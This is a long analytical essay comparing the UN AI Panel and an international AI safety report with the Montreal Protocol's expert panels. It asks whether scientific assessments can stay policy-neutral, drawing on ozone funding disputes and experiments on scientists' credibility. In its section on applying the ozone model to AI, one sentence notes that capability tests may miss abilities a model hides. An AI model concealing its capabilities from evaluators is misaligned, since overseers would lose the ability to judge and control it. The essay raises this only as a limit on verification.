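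The text around the table is more favourable to openness. In a separate box, the panel calls open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology, describes its uses in farming and medicine in the global South, and names models from China, Europe, the Emirates, Russia and elsewhere. It then warns that highly capable open models are difficult to control. The panel gives specific places and uses when it describes the benefits, but hardly mentions in the box the people who would suffer from misuse.

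Bengio and colleagues lean slightly the other way. They write that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits, such as models adapted for minority languages. But they say the benefits may outweigh the added risk only for models that "are not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. They go further in their advice to policymakers, saying that companies planning to make weights public "should not release models without evaluating risks", because the harm could be catastrophic.

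That is a recommendation, though the report promises only to avoid *specific* ones. Few people would object to it, and its purpose is explicit. It still burdens one kind of developer, since Bengio and colleagues want open-weight models to undergo tests beyond those used for closed ones. They have a good reason, since nobody can take back weights after release. But their chapter doesn't mention that developers of closed models would profit from rules that slow their free competitors.

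They do mention a risk of closed models that the panel's table omits. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have the most capable systems without the legal or commercial reasons companies have to be careful. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft by December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. An official who compared open models with perfectly secure closed ones would therefore overestimate the benefit of restrictions.

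Some experts want to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to a baseline set by existing models and other technologies. This seems fair, since there is little point in banning a model if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it favours companies that release a dangerous model second, because the first has already raised the baseline. It can also allow risk to build up over many releases. If each of 20 releases raised the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, each might pass, even though together they would add ten points.

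A neutral assessment could set out the gains and losses for each group and how good the evidence is. It wouldn't need to give both sides equal space. Governments would then have to decide whether, for example, a diagnostic tool that helps a nurse is worth the risk to her savings, because a list of gains and losses can't settle that.

### When "may help" becomes advice

The UN AI Panel also lists ways to narrow the gap between countries that build AI and countries that don't. These include investment in local computing, programmes to keep talented researchers at home, national AI safety institutes, and cheaper or earlier access to companies' models for local developers, along with credits for computing power. The panel says most of these "may help". Its remark about the Global Fund on AI appears in the same passage.

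These remedies wouldn't all help the same people. A Kenyan start-up that gets preferential access to an American company's model can offer a good product sooner, but it becomes more dependent on that company. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access while "losing practical control". Computing credits become revenue for whoever owns the data centre. Investment in local computing gives a country more control, though it would probably have to buy the chips from NVIDIA. The panel acknowledges that wider access to computing would open "new markets for suppliers".

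Nearly everything on the list gives something to poorer countries without taking much from the companies or governments that lead in AI. The list leaves out taxing AI profits, breaking up dominant firms and requiring companies to share their models. Some of these may be bad ideas, and the panel does raise competition rules and taxes elsewhere as subjects for study. But a minister who assumed the list was complete would be considering only a narrow range of options, much like the corridor Beck and Oomen describe.

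A cautiously worded sentence can still be advice. After discussing chatbots and children, the panel writes, "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is clearly a call for legislation. The panel also warns that banning all access for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare. This warning doesn't use a word like "should", but it gives governments a reason to reject a policy that some of them are considering. It is still closer to what a panel ought to do than the call for legislation, because it identifies a drawback that a government can weigh against the harm a ban would prevent.

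The panel's remark that the Global Fund "may help" amounts to advice because little analysis accompanies it. The panel doesn't estimate what the fund could buy, compare it with other ways of spending the money or say under what conditions it would fail. Guterres's target of $3 billion is less than 0.5% of the $770 billion that, by the panel's figures, five American technology companies were on course to invest in 2026. Readers learn mainly that the panel thinks well of the fund, and can't tell from the remark whether it would make a noticeable difference.

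The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could fix this by estimating how many researchers $3 billion would train, how much computing power it would buy, or how many clinics it could supply with cheaper access to existing models, and who would control the result in each case. The experts on the ozone treaty produce such estimates for its fund because governments ask them to. The panel has another chance with its next annual report, which will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Even a government that does not intend to pay into the AI fund could use the comparison, at least to explain why it prefers another option.

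## Why the ozone panels could advise on exemptions and payments

Like the AI bodies, the Montreal Protocol's technology panel promises not to recommend policy. Yet in 2024 it advised governments on how much of a restricted pesticide Canadian strawberry nurseries could use, and in May 2026 it estimated that a fund for developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion over three years. If the UN AI Panel had estimated how much the proposed Global Fund on AI needs, at least one government would probably have accused it of taking sides.

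The ozone experts can advise on exemptions and payments largely because governments had already settled many of the questions about who should get what before asking for advice. It is less clear whether that made the advice neutral or just gave people less reason to complain about it.

### How the panels report to governments

Delegates from the treaty's 198 parties meet every autumn to make decisions. The three panels produce assessments every four years and answer the parties' questions in between. The science and technology panels are now trying to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, an extremely strong greenhouse gas, than expected from governments' own reports.

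The technology panel has the most work. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), it has 19 members and five committees, and relies on more than 150 volunteer experts on subjects ranging from aircraft fire extinguishers to asthma inhalers. Each summer, its experts present their findings to a working group and delegates question them. The parties decide what to do in the autumn.

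Under its terms of reference, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the panel may not judge whether a country's plans or regulations have succeeded. It must balance the expertise on its committees "so that their reports and information are comprehensive, objective and policy-neutral". Neutrality in this sense depends more on who writes a report than on what they leave out. Members declare their interests every year, and the rest of the panel can exclude a member from a topic by a three-quarters vote. A strong opinion doesn't count as a conflict of interest.

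The panel sometimes goes beyond narrow questions. In July 2026 it warned delegates that broad rules on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, could make some substitutes for ozone-depleting substances hard to get, and it called on governments to bring their rules closer together. When the European Union, which was preparing its own PFAS proposal, asked about this, the panel replied that it is always "policy neutral". But the parties have never agreed on how to weigh PFAS pollution against the supply of substitutes, so the panel gave this advice without an agreed rule to apply.

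### An exemption for strawberry plants

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, destroys ozone. Developed countries agreed to stop using it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol allow exemptions for "critical" uses. Under the test they set in 1997, a government has to show that going without methyl bromide would seriously disrupt a market, and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative.

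Canada wanted an exemption to use methyl bromide in 2025 for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to fruit growers. It sent its case to the panel's methyl bromide committee (MBTOC), which published interim recommendations in May 2024 in *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024*. Delegates could discuss these that summer, before the committee finished its evaluation. That autumn in Bangkok, the parties approved 2.85 tonnes and told Canada to subtract any stocks it already had, according to the decision on the Ozone Secretariat's website. They wrote that governments should try to respect the results of the panel's work. This gives the panel's figures some weight but leaves the decision to governments.

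Canada was the only country on the list of critical uses for 2024, when it received 3.857 tonnes of methyl bromide. It promised not to request an exemption again for 2026, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. In June 2025 its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025) reported.

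The parties had already said who could qualify for an exemption, so the committee didn't have to decide whether strawberry nurseries deserved special treatment. It had to judge whether other treatments would work on those plants in that soil, at a cost the nursery could afford. Judging what a nursery can afford isn't purely technical, but so few tonnes were at stake that nobody had much reason to fight over it.

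Critics could also have questioned the committee's impartiality. Ian Porter, one of its co-chairs, states in the Ozone Secretariat's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026) that he has led research programmes on alternatives to methyl bromide. A nursery might suspect him of overrating these alternatives, but he also knows far more than most people about where they fail.

### How $1.7 billion became $695 million

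The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by obeying the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory or retraining technicians. It has approved $4.38 billion for 144 countries since 1991. Developed countries contribute in proportion to their UN dues, and none pays more than 22% of the total. The panel estimates how much money developing countries need, and a formula that governments negotiated largely determines who pays it.

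The latest round began in Nairobi in November 2025, when the parties told the panel to estimate the cost of complying with the treaty's deadlines. They wanted it calculated independently of the fund's own business plan, using the costs of earlier projects as well as official price guidelines. The panel set up a task force of 18 people, 12 of them from developing countries.

TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) covers two families of chemicals, mostly used for cooling. HCFCs damage the ozone layer, and developing countries have to stop using nearly all of them by 2030. HFCs replaced them and are harmless to ozone, but they warm the planet, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce their use too.

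| Stage of the 2027–2029 round | Amount |
|---|---|
| The panel's first estimate, May 2026 | $1,282–1,755 million |
| The panel's revised estimate, before the November meeting | $1,230–1,692 million |
| The budget the parties agreed in November 2026 | $695 million |
| New contributions within that budget | $360 million |

More than half of the $473 million range in the first estimate comes from the timing of spending on HFCs. The panel offered two schedules, one of which puts about $270 million more into the first three years, though both come to roughly the same total by 2035. Most of the rest of the range depends on the panel's assumptions about the cost of converting factories.

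The panel also had to choose where to measure cuts from. Suppose a country's baseline is 100 tonnes of HFCs, it now uses 85, and it may use no more than 90 in 2029. If the panel measures from the baseline, the country has to eliminate 10 tonnes, and the fund should help. But the country has already met the target if cuts are measured from current use, so it needs nothing. A government with growing cities could fairly object that its people are buying air conditioners and that staying within the limit will cost money.

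When the panel presented its estimate in Bangkok in July, the American delegation complained that it was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Canada, Japan and the European Union also wanted figures based on actual use. The panel answered that its instructions required it to measure from the baseline. China, Indonesia, Lebanon and Türkiye wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified. Others wanted a higher estimate because the panel had described the costs of digital tools and of collecting old refrigerants but had not added them to the total.

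Delegates spent much of the week negotiating what the panel should recalculate. They asked it to work out costs from past experience in three different ways, as listed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Suggestions for additional analysis in a supplementary report on the MLF replenishment*. The revised range was only about 4% lower at each end, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the final negotiations.

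In November, governments meeting in Kigali agreed on a budget of 57% of the panel's lowest figure. The Ozone Secretariat reports that nearly half of the budget, $335 million, was carried over. The new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years, even before allowing for inflation. The secretariat calls the package "adequate", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it didn't reflect what countries would need.

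Donors had some reason to doubt the panel's figures. The carry-over equals about a third of the previous budget of $965 million, so the fund had received more than it could spend in time. Still, anyone can calculate from the panel's estimate that the budget is at least $535 million less than the experts thought necessary. A minister in a developing country can ask donors to explain that shortfall, whereas a statement that a fund "may help" gives a minister no shortfall to ask about.

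### Parson's case for industry experts

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson argued that advice about feasible substitutes did more to strengthen the treaty than scientific consensus did. When governments signed it in 1987, scientists still disagreed about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century.

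Two years later the first technology panel reported that the world could do without almost all CFCs by 2000. Governments agreed in 1990 to eliminate them by then, and in 1992 developed countries moved their own deadline forward to 1996. Before each decision, experts had told governments that industry could phase out CFCs faster than governments had assumed.

Many of these experts worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, but Parson thought their interests often favored finding substitutes over making excuses. An engineer at an electronics firm who needed a new way to clean circuit boards could solve the problem faster by working with engineers from other firms. A company that had already switched wanted its rivals to have to switch too. And anyone who claimed that a substitute couldn't work had to say so in front of people who might be using it.

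The panel also reported only how much industry could cut, and by when. It left governments to decide how much industry should cut, which was the question they were arguing about. Its findings still put pressure on governments, because they usually showed that industry could cut more than expected.

The effect of this advice is hard to separate from that of the science. In March 1988, DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, days after an international group of scientists reported that ozone was declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Without findings like that, few firms would have sent their engineers to look for substitutes. Parson's argument is more convincing about the speed of the cuts than about why governments wanted them at all.

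### American strawberries

Methyl bromide was a harder test of the argument. In 2003 the United States asked for exemptions to use about 39% of its 1991 amount in 2005, the first year of the ban. The treaty limited it to 30% at the time, so it was asking to use more after the ban than it was allowed before. Much of this was for strawberry and tomato growers, mainly in California and Florida.

The parties failed to agree in Nairobi that November and had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. They allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, part of which had to come from stocks. They later allowed more, and a US Environmental Protection Agency rule, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005), authorised about 611 additional tonnes. That supplement was over 200 times Canada's entire exemption for 2025.

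Much of the dispute was about the word "economically". Suppose a grower earns $5,000 a hectare with methyl bromide and $3,500 with the best alternative. She can stay in business, so the alternative is feasible in one sense, but she loses 30% of her income. An agronomist can measure that loss in the field but can't determine from it how much a grower ought to give up for the ozone layer. In 2005, the economists Stephen DeCanio and Catherine Norman examined what economic feasibility should mean for these exemptions.

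Foreign competition made the question harder. If every grower in the world had to switch at the same time, prices would rise and shoppers would bear some of the cost. But Mexico, as a developing country, had until 2015 to switch. The extra time made the treaty fair to Mexican growers, and it also gave American growers an argument for an exemption, because their Mexican competitors did not have to switch yet.

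The sociologist Brian Gareau argued in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that protecting American growers' market position had replaced protecting the ozone layer as the main concern in these talks, and that expertise had become part of the dispute. The people who know most about fumigation tend to work with growers, with fumigant makers or on competing products. With CFCs, such interests often pushed firms to move faster, but a strawberry grower gained little from being first to give up a treatment that worked. A trial on one farm was also weaker evidence about the next, because the soil and pests might differ.

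The exemptions did shrink, and the United States stopped requesting them after 2016. The yearly reviews probably helped, since the committee checked each request against the latest evidence on alternatives. But this took 12 years from the date of the ban. The advice worked much more slowly once people disagreed about who should bear the cost.

Methyl bromide also has uses that the parties have never agreed to limit. Exporters fumigate timber, grain and fruit with it to keep pests from crossing borders. The committee told delegates in July 2026 that the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling because these uses continue, even though safe and effective alternatives exist. New Zealand and China have sharply reduced their use, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs. Here, advice about substitutes was not enough by itself to make governments act. In November they decided instead that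 the committee could normally report every two years.

### Would the arrangement work for AI?

The ozone experts could give such specific advice because governments had agreed on a goal of cutting named chemicals to nearly zero by set dates. Governments haven't agreed to restrict any kind of AI model worldwide, so no country can ask the UN AI Panel for an exemption. Governments also want AI for its benefits, whereas hardly anybody wanted CFCs except to keep food cold or clean circuit boards.

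The chemicals are also easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model. Customs officers can weigh a shipment, and scientists can check countries' reports against air samples. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets. The unexplained HFC-23 shows that the records can be wrong and that scientists can discover this. With AI, inspectors could count chips and large data centres if governments let them in, but they would have no check like air sampling to detect a copied model. Tests of a model's abilities may also miss some that it hides.

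AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and models, as was true of CFCs. Methyl bromide also had few producers, but the fight over it came from its users. Open-weight models could follow that pattern. A government might persuade ten developers to stop releasing powerful ones, then face opposition from thousands of clinics, start-ups and universities that had built on earlier versions.

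Whether AI has substitutes depends on what people use it for. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is a little like changing the coolant in a refrigerator, because most users get the same service with less danger. Replacing an open-weight model with a closed one changes more. A clinic using the open one would lose its independence from foreign companies, and engineers couldn't tell the clinic how much that independence was worth.

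AI governance differs most from the ozone treaty on deadlines and funding. The treaty makes a developing country eligible for help if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) per person at a certain date. This test is crude enough to count Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as developing countries, but governments accepted it as part of a bargain. In Kigali they added a second, slower timetable for ten countries, including India, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Scientists could not have derived these groups from chemistry, and nobody asked the panels to define them.

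Governments could in principle make a similar bargain over AI. Suppose they agreed to restrict powerful open-weight models, but let clinics in poorer countries keep using them for another ten years and set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching after that. If a closed service cost each clinic $12,000 a year and running an open model cost $7,000, the fund would owe each clinic $5,000 a year, or $100 million a year for 20,000 clinics. An expert panel could check those figures and say how many clinics had no alternative, without deciding whether poorer countries deserved the money.

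When the Multilateral Fund pays to convert a refrigerator factory, the owner still has a factory that makes refrigerators. But a fund that paid for a clinic's subscription would replace the service without restoring the clinic's control over it, so governments would have to negotiate guarantees about access and prices as well as an amount of money.

### Were the panels neutral, or were the losers paid?

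People could conclude from the ozone treaty that governments should settle distribution in a negotiation, so that experts can stick to technical questions. The Canadian exemption fits this well, because the parties had written the test, the committee applied it, and nobody needed a theory of justice to approve 2.85 tonnes. The PFAS episode fits too, since the panel's advice became harder to call neutral when it moved beyond what the parties had agreed.

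On a more sceptical reading, the panels were never neutral, and governments compensated enough of the losers to keep them from objecting. Industry experts helped decide which substitutes counted as feasible, and some of their companies stood to sell those substitutes. Developing countries accepted the results partly because someone else was paying. American growers got no money from the fund, but they got exemptions, which were valuable to any grower who would otherwise have lost 30% of her income.

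The two readings differ over what should happen when money is short. If a negotiated rule keeps the technical advice separate, donors should be able to accept the panel's estimate and then admit that they won't pay it. If compensation was what kept people quiet, donors should start attacking the estimate. In 2026 they did attack it, and countries on both sides wanted the panel to change its assumptions in their favour. This seems to support the sceptics.

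But the delegates argued within limits the treaty had set. Nobody at the July meeting proposed abolishing the fund, and delegates who disliked the panel's assumptions asked it for more calculations. Small island states complained that their fixed costs are high even though they use very little refrigerant, since a country needs customs training whether it imports ten tonnes or a thousand. This dispute was about how to apply a rule on costs, so the panel could help by estimating the cost of training.

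The negotiated rule seems to have done more than secure silence, but it didn't make the panel's choices neutral in their effects. Someone still had to choose between baselines and actual use, and that choice could move money from one group of countries to another. The parties made the choice easier to defend by giving the panel written instructions and asking it to publish its calculations in an appendix. When the United States objected to the baseline, the panel could point to instructions that all the parties, including the United States, had adopted the year before.

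## Whether openness about values would cost an assessment its credibility

Unlike the ozone experts, the AI bodies have no agreed instructions for findings that affect who benefits. If a finding depends on a value judgement, they have to decide whether to say so.

The usual argument for saying little about values is that, even if experts can't avoid value judgements, they may lose the readers they most need by seeming to take sides. For example, an American senator who suspects the UN AI Panel of wanting to give away American computing power may stop reading before the pages on cyberattacks, where the senator and the panel might well agree.

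The claim that openness about values reduces an assessment's credibility is about how people behave, so researchers can test it. Most of their experiments, though, involve individual scientists and ordinary Americans rather than international bodies and governments. A scientist can "take sides" by admitting to a value judgement, calling for a policy or backing a candidate, and these seem to affect credibility quite differently.

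### Scientists who call for a policy

In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with a fictional climate expert called Dave Wilson. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans read a short biography of Wilson and then one of six Facebook posts in his name. In one post he only discussed new evidence. In others he called for action on climate change in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants.

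One of the researchers described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Readers found Wilson about as credible when he called for general action, or even for cuts at coal plants, as when he only presented evidence. He lost credibility only when he argued for building nuclear plants.

A rule against prescribing policy would forbid both the coal post and the nuclear post, but readers objected only to the nuclear one. They may care less about whether a scientist recommends something than about whether the recommendation is controversial. That could be a problem for AI experts who want to advise on distribution. A restriction on open-weight models, for example, has obvious losers, so readers might treat a call for such a restriction more like the nuclear post than the coal post.

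The experiment could also have missed a small loss of credibility, since only about 200 people would have read each post if the groups were equal. Readers saw Wilson promote an interview but didn't see the interview, and they rated all his posts as more scientific than political. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he advocated anything. Careful wording may not help an assessment body regain the trust of similar readers.

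*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment in which 996 people read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version and half read one with added advice, including "get rid of those garden tiles!" The second group even found the professor more credible overall, and in particular thought he cared more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action.

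The researchers chose gardens partly because hardly anyone argues about them. What people plant in their gardens doesn't threaten their neighbours' livelihoods. The result suggests that people don't automatically distrust a scientist who gives advice, but it can't show how they would react to advice that costs them money.

### A journal that backs a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment, run the following summer, on how the endorsement affected readers' trust. Half of the 4,260 American participants read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new page design. Both groups then answered questions about the journal, the candidates and scientists in general.

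The results below are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom fifth.

| What participants rated | Change among Trump supporters | Change among Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Whether *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
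| Whether US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Whether US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The endorsement also made Trump supporters less likely to choose an article from *Nature*. When Zhang offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, 37% of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for the one from *Nature*, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The journal risked a good deal of trust, yet the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

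*Nature* is an institution with a reputation for expertise, so it resembles an assessment body more than Dave Wilson does. But an assessment body is unlikely to endorse a candidate, and Zhang didn't test much milder statements, such as saying that a damage estimate counts every life equally. Zhang also asked each person only once, so the study doesn't show how long the distrust lasted.

Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure that it did. This difference may matter more for assessment bodies than the headline result. If surprise causes the loss, a body that has promised for decades to be neutral stands to lose more trust from an obvious value judgement than one that has always stated its values. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this explanation. In that research, a persuasive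 tone lowered trust because it clashed with what people expected, and the loss disappeared when scientists were open about their motives.

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that even individual scientists lose credibility when they show a party preference. They asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political tweets. Participants rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. For moderates of either party, the drop was under 10%. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results.

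This supports the practical defence of neutrality, at least where party politics is involved. But Alabrese and colleagues also tested economists who shared research on a politically charged subject without showing any party preference. Republicans found them less credible when the research went against Republican views. A panel could therefore lose credibility with some readers by reporting that a few companies own most of the computing power, even if it recommended no action.

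### What people in 68 countries want

Americans are unusually divided over science, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would react. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it wasn't low in any country. In most countries, people's trust had no clear link to their politics.

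Only 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter took no side on questions like this, which leaves roughly half in favour. Of four possible research goals, reducing poverty was the one on which people thought scientists' efforts fell furthest short of what they wanted. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants scientists to avoid questions of distribution, though they don't show that people would welcome a chapter on who gains from AI.

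The survey has its own weaknesses as a test. Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general and didn't mention any field or policy. People may like the idea of scientists who speak up but object when one attacks the industry they work in. The researchers also did nearly all their interviews online, and in some countries only in English or French, so their sample probably included too many educated people.

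Public opinion also matters less to an assessment body than the opinions of a few governments. Any government can block a sentence in an IPCC summary, so a change of tone that pleased 190 governments and enraged five could easily weaken the text. For an AI assessment, losing the United States or China would do more harm than a small fall in average trust. Nobody has run an experiment on how governments react to openness about values, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

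### How IPCC authors see the line

People who write assessments have had to guess what governments will tolerate. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports on interviews that sociologists at Örebro University in Sweden held with 18 IPCC experts in 2020. All 18 accepted that the IPCC should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and thought it had largely managed this. But some described the work as purely scientific, while others said that political considerations inevitably enter once scientists try to be useful.

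The experts described three main ways to avoid being prescriptive. One is to write about options and their consequences and avoid talking about responsibility. Another is to start from goals that governments have already adopted, such as those of the Paris Agreement. The third is to describe climate change in terms that politicians already use.

The first of these bears directly on who gains and who loses, because it excludes facts such as which countries and industries emit the most. The Örebro researchers say that leaving such facts out "seems to have more to do with strategic considerations" than with relevance. If so, the authors were doing in advance what governments did in Berlin, but outsiders cannot look up sentences that cautious authors never wrote.

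Starting from goals that governments have adopted is more defensible, and the ozone panels work much the same way. This helps AI experts less, because governments have adopted few AI goals precise enough to measure anything against. Using politicians' terms makes a report easier to read, but it favours whoever chose the terms.

Some of the experts also noticed a difference between what the IPCC writes and what its leaders say. One recalled hearing repeatedly that authors must not prescribe, and then watching the heads of the IPCC say things that sounded "a little bit or a lot like advocacy". This difference has persisted for years, perhaps because governments object less to advocacy in a speech than in a text they have to approve.

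Gundersen (2020), in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant*, found a similar tension in another set of interviews with IPCC authors. They supported aiming for the value-free ideal, both in their reports and when speaking about politics in public. But they also believed that scientists have moral responsibilities and should produce work policymakers can use, and Gundersen argues that these beliefs challenge the ideal.

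These views come from people with a stake in the answer, since few authors would want to say that their own report had broken its promise. The Örebro researchers approached about 60 experts, of whom 18 took part, and only three of the 18 came from the global South. An author from a country that had wanted the report to say more about responsibility might have described the first method less approvingly.

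One of the 18 experts thought that credibility depended heavily on who the authors were. This expert said that half a dozen well-chosen white European men could write a very good report on climate change, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact" because nobody would see it as representing the world's scientists. If that is right, readers can dismiss a report because of who wrote it, before they reach any of its value judgements.

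### Did neutral wording keep the United States in?

The recent behaviour of the United States casts doubt on the idea that neutrality keeps governments involved. It has opposed, left or stopped appearing in three bodies, all of which promise not to prescribe policy.

The AI Safety Report had an American nominee on its advisory panel in 2025 and none on the 2026 list. The list gives no reasons, so the absence could reflect a refusal or neglect. A change in American policy seems a more likely cause than anything in the report. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) contrasts two vice presidents' remarks at international AI summits. In 2023 Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". In 2025 J. D. Vance said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety.

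Meanwhile, the report's writers had dropped most of their more divisive topics. If that was enough to keep a reluctant government involved, the United States should have been easier to keep involved in 2026 than in 2025.

Wording is unlikely to explain the other two decisions either. The United States voted against appointing the UN AI Panel's members before they had written anything, and it left the IPCC along with dozens of other organisations.

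The United States has remained in the ozone treaty, whose technology panel gives the most specific advice of any of these bodies. It may have stayed because the treaty gives it a say over funding, or because American companies sell substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals. Either way, a government's interests seem to affect whether it takes part more than the wording of expert advice does.

Neutral wording may still be useful. The promise of neutrality may have reassured many of the governments that voted for the panel's members, since the panel's reports commit them to nothing. But nobody knows how many governments would have joined a panel that made recommendations, because the UN never proposed one.

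So the promise probably helps with willing but nervous governments, but it does little to persuade one that objects to the whole assessment. A body that removes facts about who gains and who loses in order to win back such a government may fail, and it will leave the governments that did join with a less useful report.

### Saying which values a finding depends on

An assessment body could be more open about values without campaigning. It could state its findings conditionally, as Carrier recommends, so that readers see which conclusion follows from which value.

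Some experiments bear on whether an assessment would lose trust if it were open about values. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested how people see scientists who acknowledge their values. They varied whether the scientist's conclusion seemed to fit those values or go against them, and whether the scientist was assessing evidence or recommending a policy. Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated an experiment from that study and compared the two sets of results. They found no evidence that people penalised the scientist for being open about values, or that they trusted a scientist more for holding the same values as they did.

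Failing to find a credibility penalty doesn't prove that there is none. An assessment body would also be doing something slightly different from a scientist who discloses personal values, since it would describe values its readers hold without adopting any of them. That ought to be less provocative, though nobody seems to have tested how ministers respond to it.

For example, Bengio and colleagues' advice that companies planning to make a model's weights public "should not release models without evaluating risks" could become:

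Once a developer has released a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. A government that cares most about preventing rare but very large harms therefore has a strong reason to require tests before release. A government that cares most about wide access should consider who pays for the tests, because a large company can afford them more easily than a university or a small firm. It could require the tests and still protect access by covering the costs for universities and small firms.

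Both versions state the same facts about weights. The original supports one policy and leaves readers to work out that it burdens small developers more than large ones. The conditional version states that burden and a way to reduce it. It also treats access as a legitimate goal, while an official in Nairobi who read the original might feel that the experts had overlooked it.

The main objection to being open about values is that somebody still has to choose which ones to include. This version mentions two. It omits the view of a government that wants its own companies to overtake foreign ones, and the fact that developers of closed models would profit if testing slowed their rivals. Adding every view would make the passage unreadable.

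People also tend to drop the conditions when they quote a finding, as climate negotiators did with the IPCC's 43% figure. Authors can make this harder by putting the condition in the same sentence as the conclusion, but a minister can still quote only part of that sentence.

### Mapmakers and honest brokers

Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch would apply the same idea to whole policies. In their version of mapmaking, experts trace several routes to a goal and describe the side effects of each in terms that people with rival values would recognise. Policymakers and others then reconsider the goal itself in light of what reaching it would require.

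Suppose a government asks experts how to prevent the misuse of AI. They report that keeping models closed would give developers more control but would make clinics depend on a foreign supplier. The government might decide that it had stated its goal badly, and that it wants to prevent misuse without making clinics easier to cut off. The experts would then look for ways to meet the new goal, such as closed models with guaranteed access. Under the simple model of advice, in which politicians set the goal and scientists supply the means, the experts' findings would not have changed the goal.

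Havstad and Brown reply that experts can't defer every value judgement to policymakers, because scientists make such judgements throughout their work and many are hard to reverse. If a map depended on just ten choices with two options each, the experts would need 1,024 maps to show every combination. So they have to settle most of these choices themselves, and deciding which ones are important enough to show policymakers is another value judgement.

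This is a good argument against calling the map neutral, but a weaker one against drawing it. The adviser in the river example could still leave the largest judgement to the town council. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's approach works best when a few large choices account for most of the difference in the results, which experts can often check by changing one assumption at a time.

In 2007, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished four roles for scientists. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, a science arbiter answers factual questions, and an issue advocate argues for a particular choice. An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out a range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

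An honest broker would have told the city council about the bus lane. A broker would likewise add taxes on AI profits and rules on sharing models to the UN panel's mostly painless remedies for the gap between countries that build AI and those that don't. The panel could then show readers options that take something from the leading companies, without having to recommend any of them.

It is hard for brokers to know when to stop adding options. Including options that no government would consider wastes readers' time, but leaving them out means deciding what is politically possible, which is partly politicians' job. A very long list can also help people who want nothing to happen, because they can always ask for one more option to be studied. A panel could reduce the problem by inviting governments and outside groups to propose options before it starts, then publishing the ones it rejected with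 a short reason for each.

### Publishing disagreements

An assessment body can also show where its members disagree. According to Bommasani, IPCC reports may describe alternative interpretations of the evidence and record dissenting comments from authors or reviewers. The UN AI Panel has so far told readers only that its members needn't agree with every point.

Publishing dissent could improve scientists' reputation where it is weakest. Cologna and colleagues found that 78% of people considered scientists qualified, but only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. A panel that printed a serious objection along with its reply would at least show that it had listened. This is a guess, since the survey didn't test any remedy.

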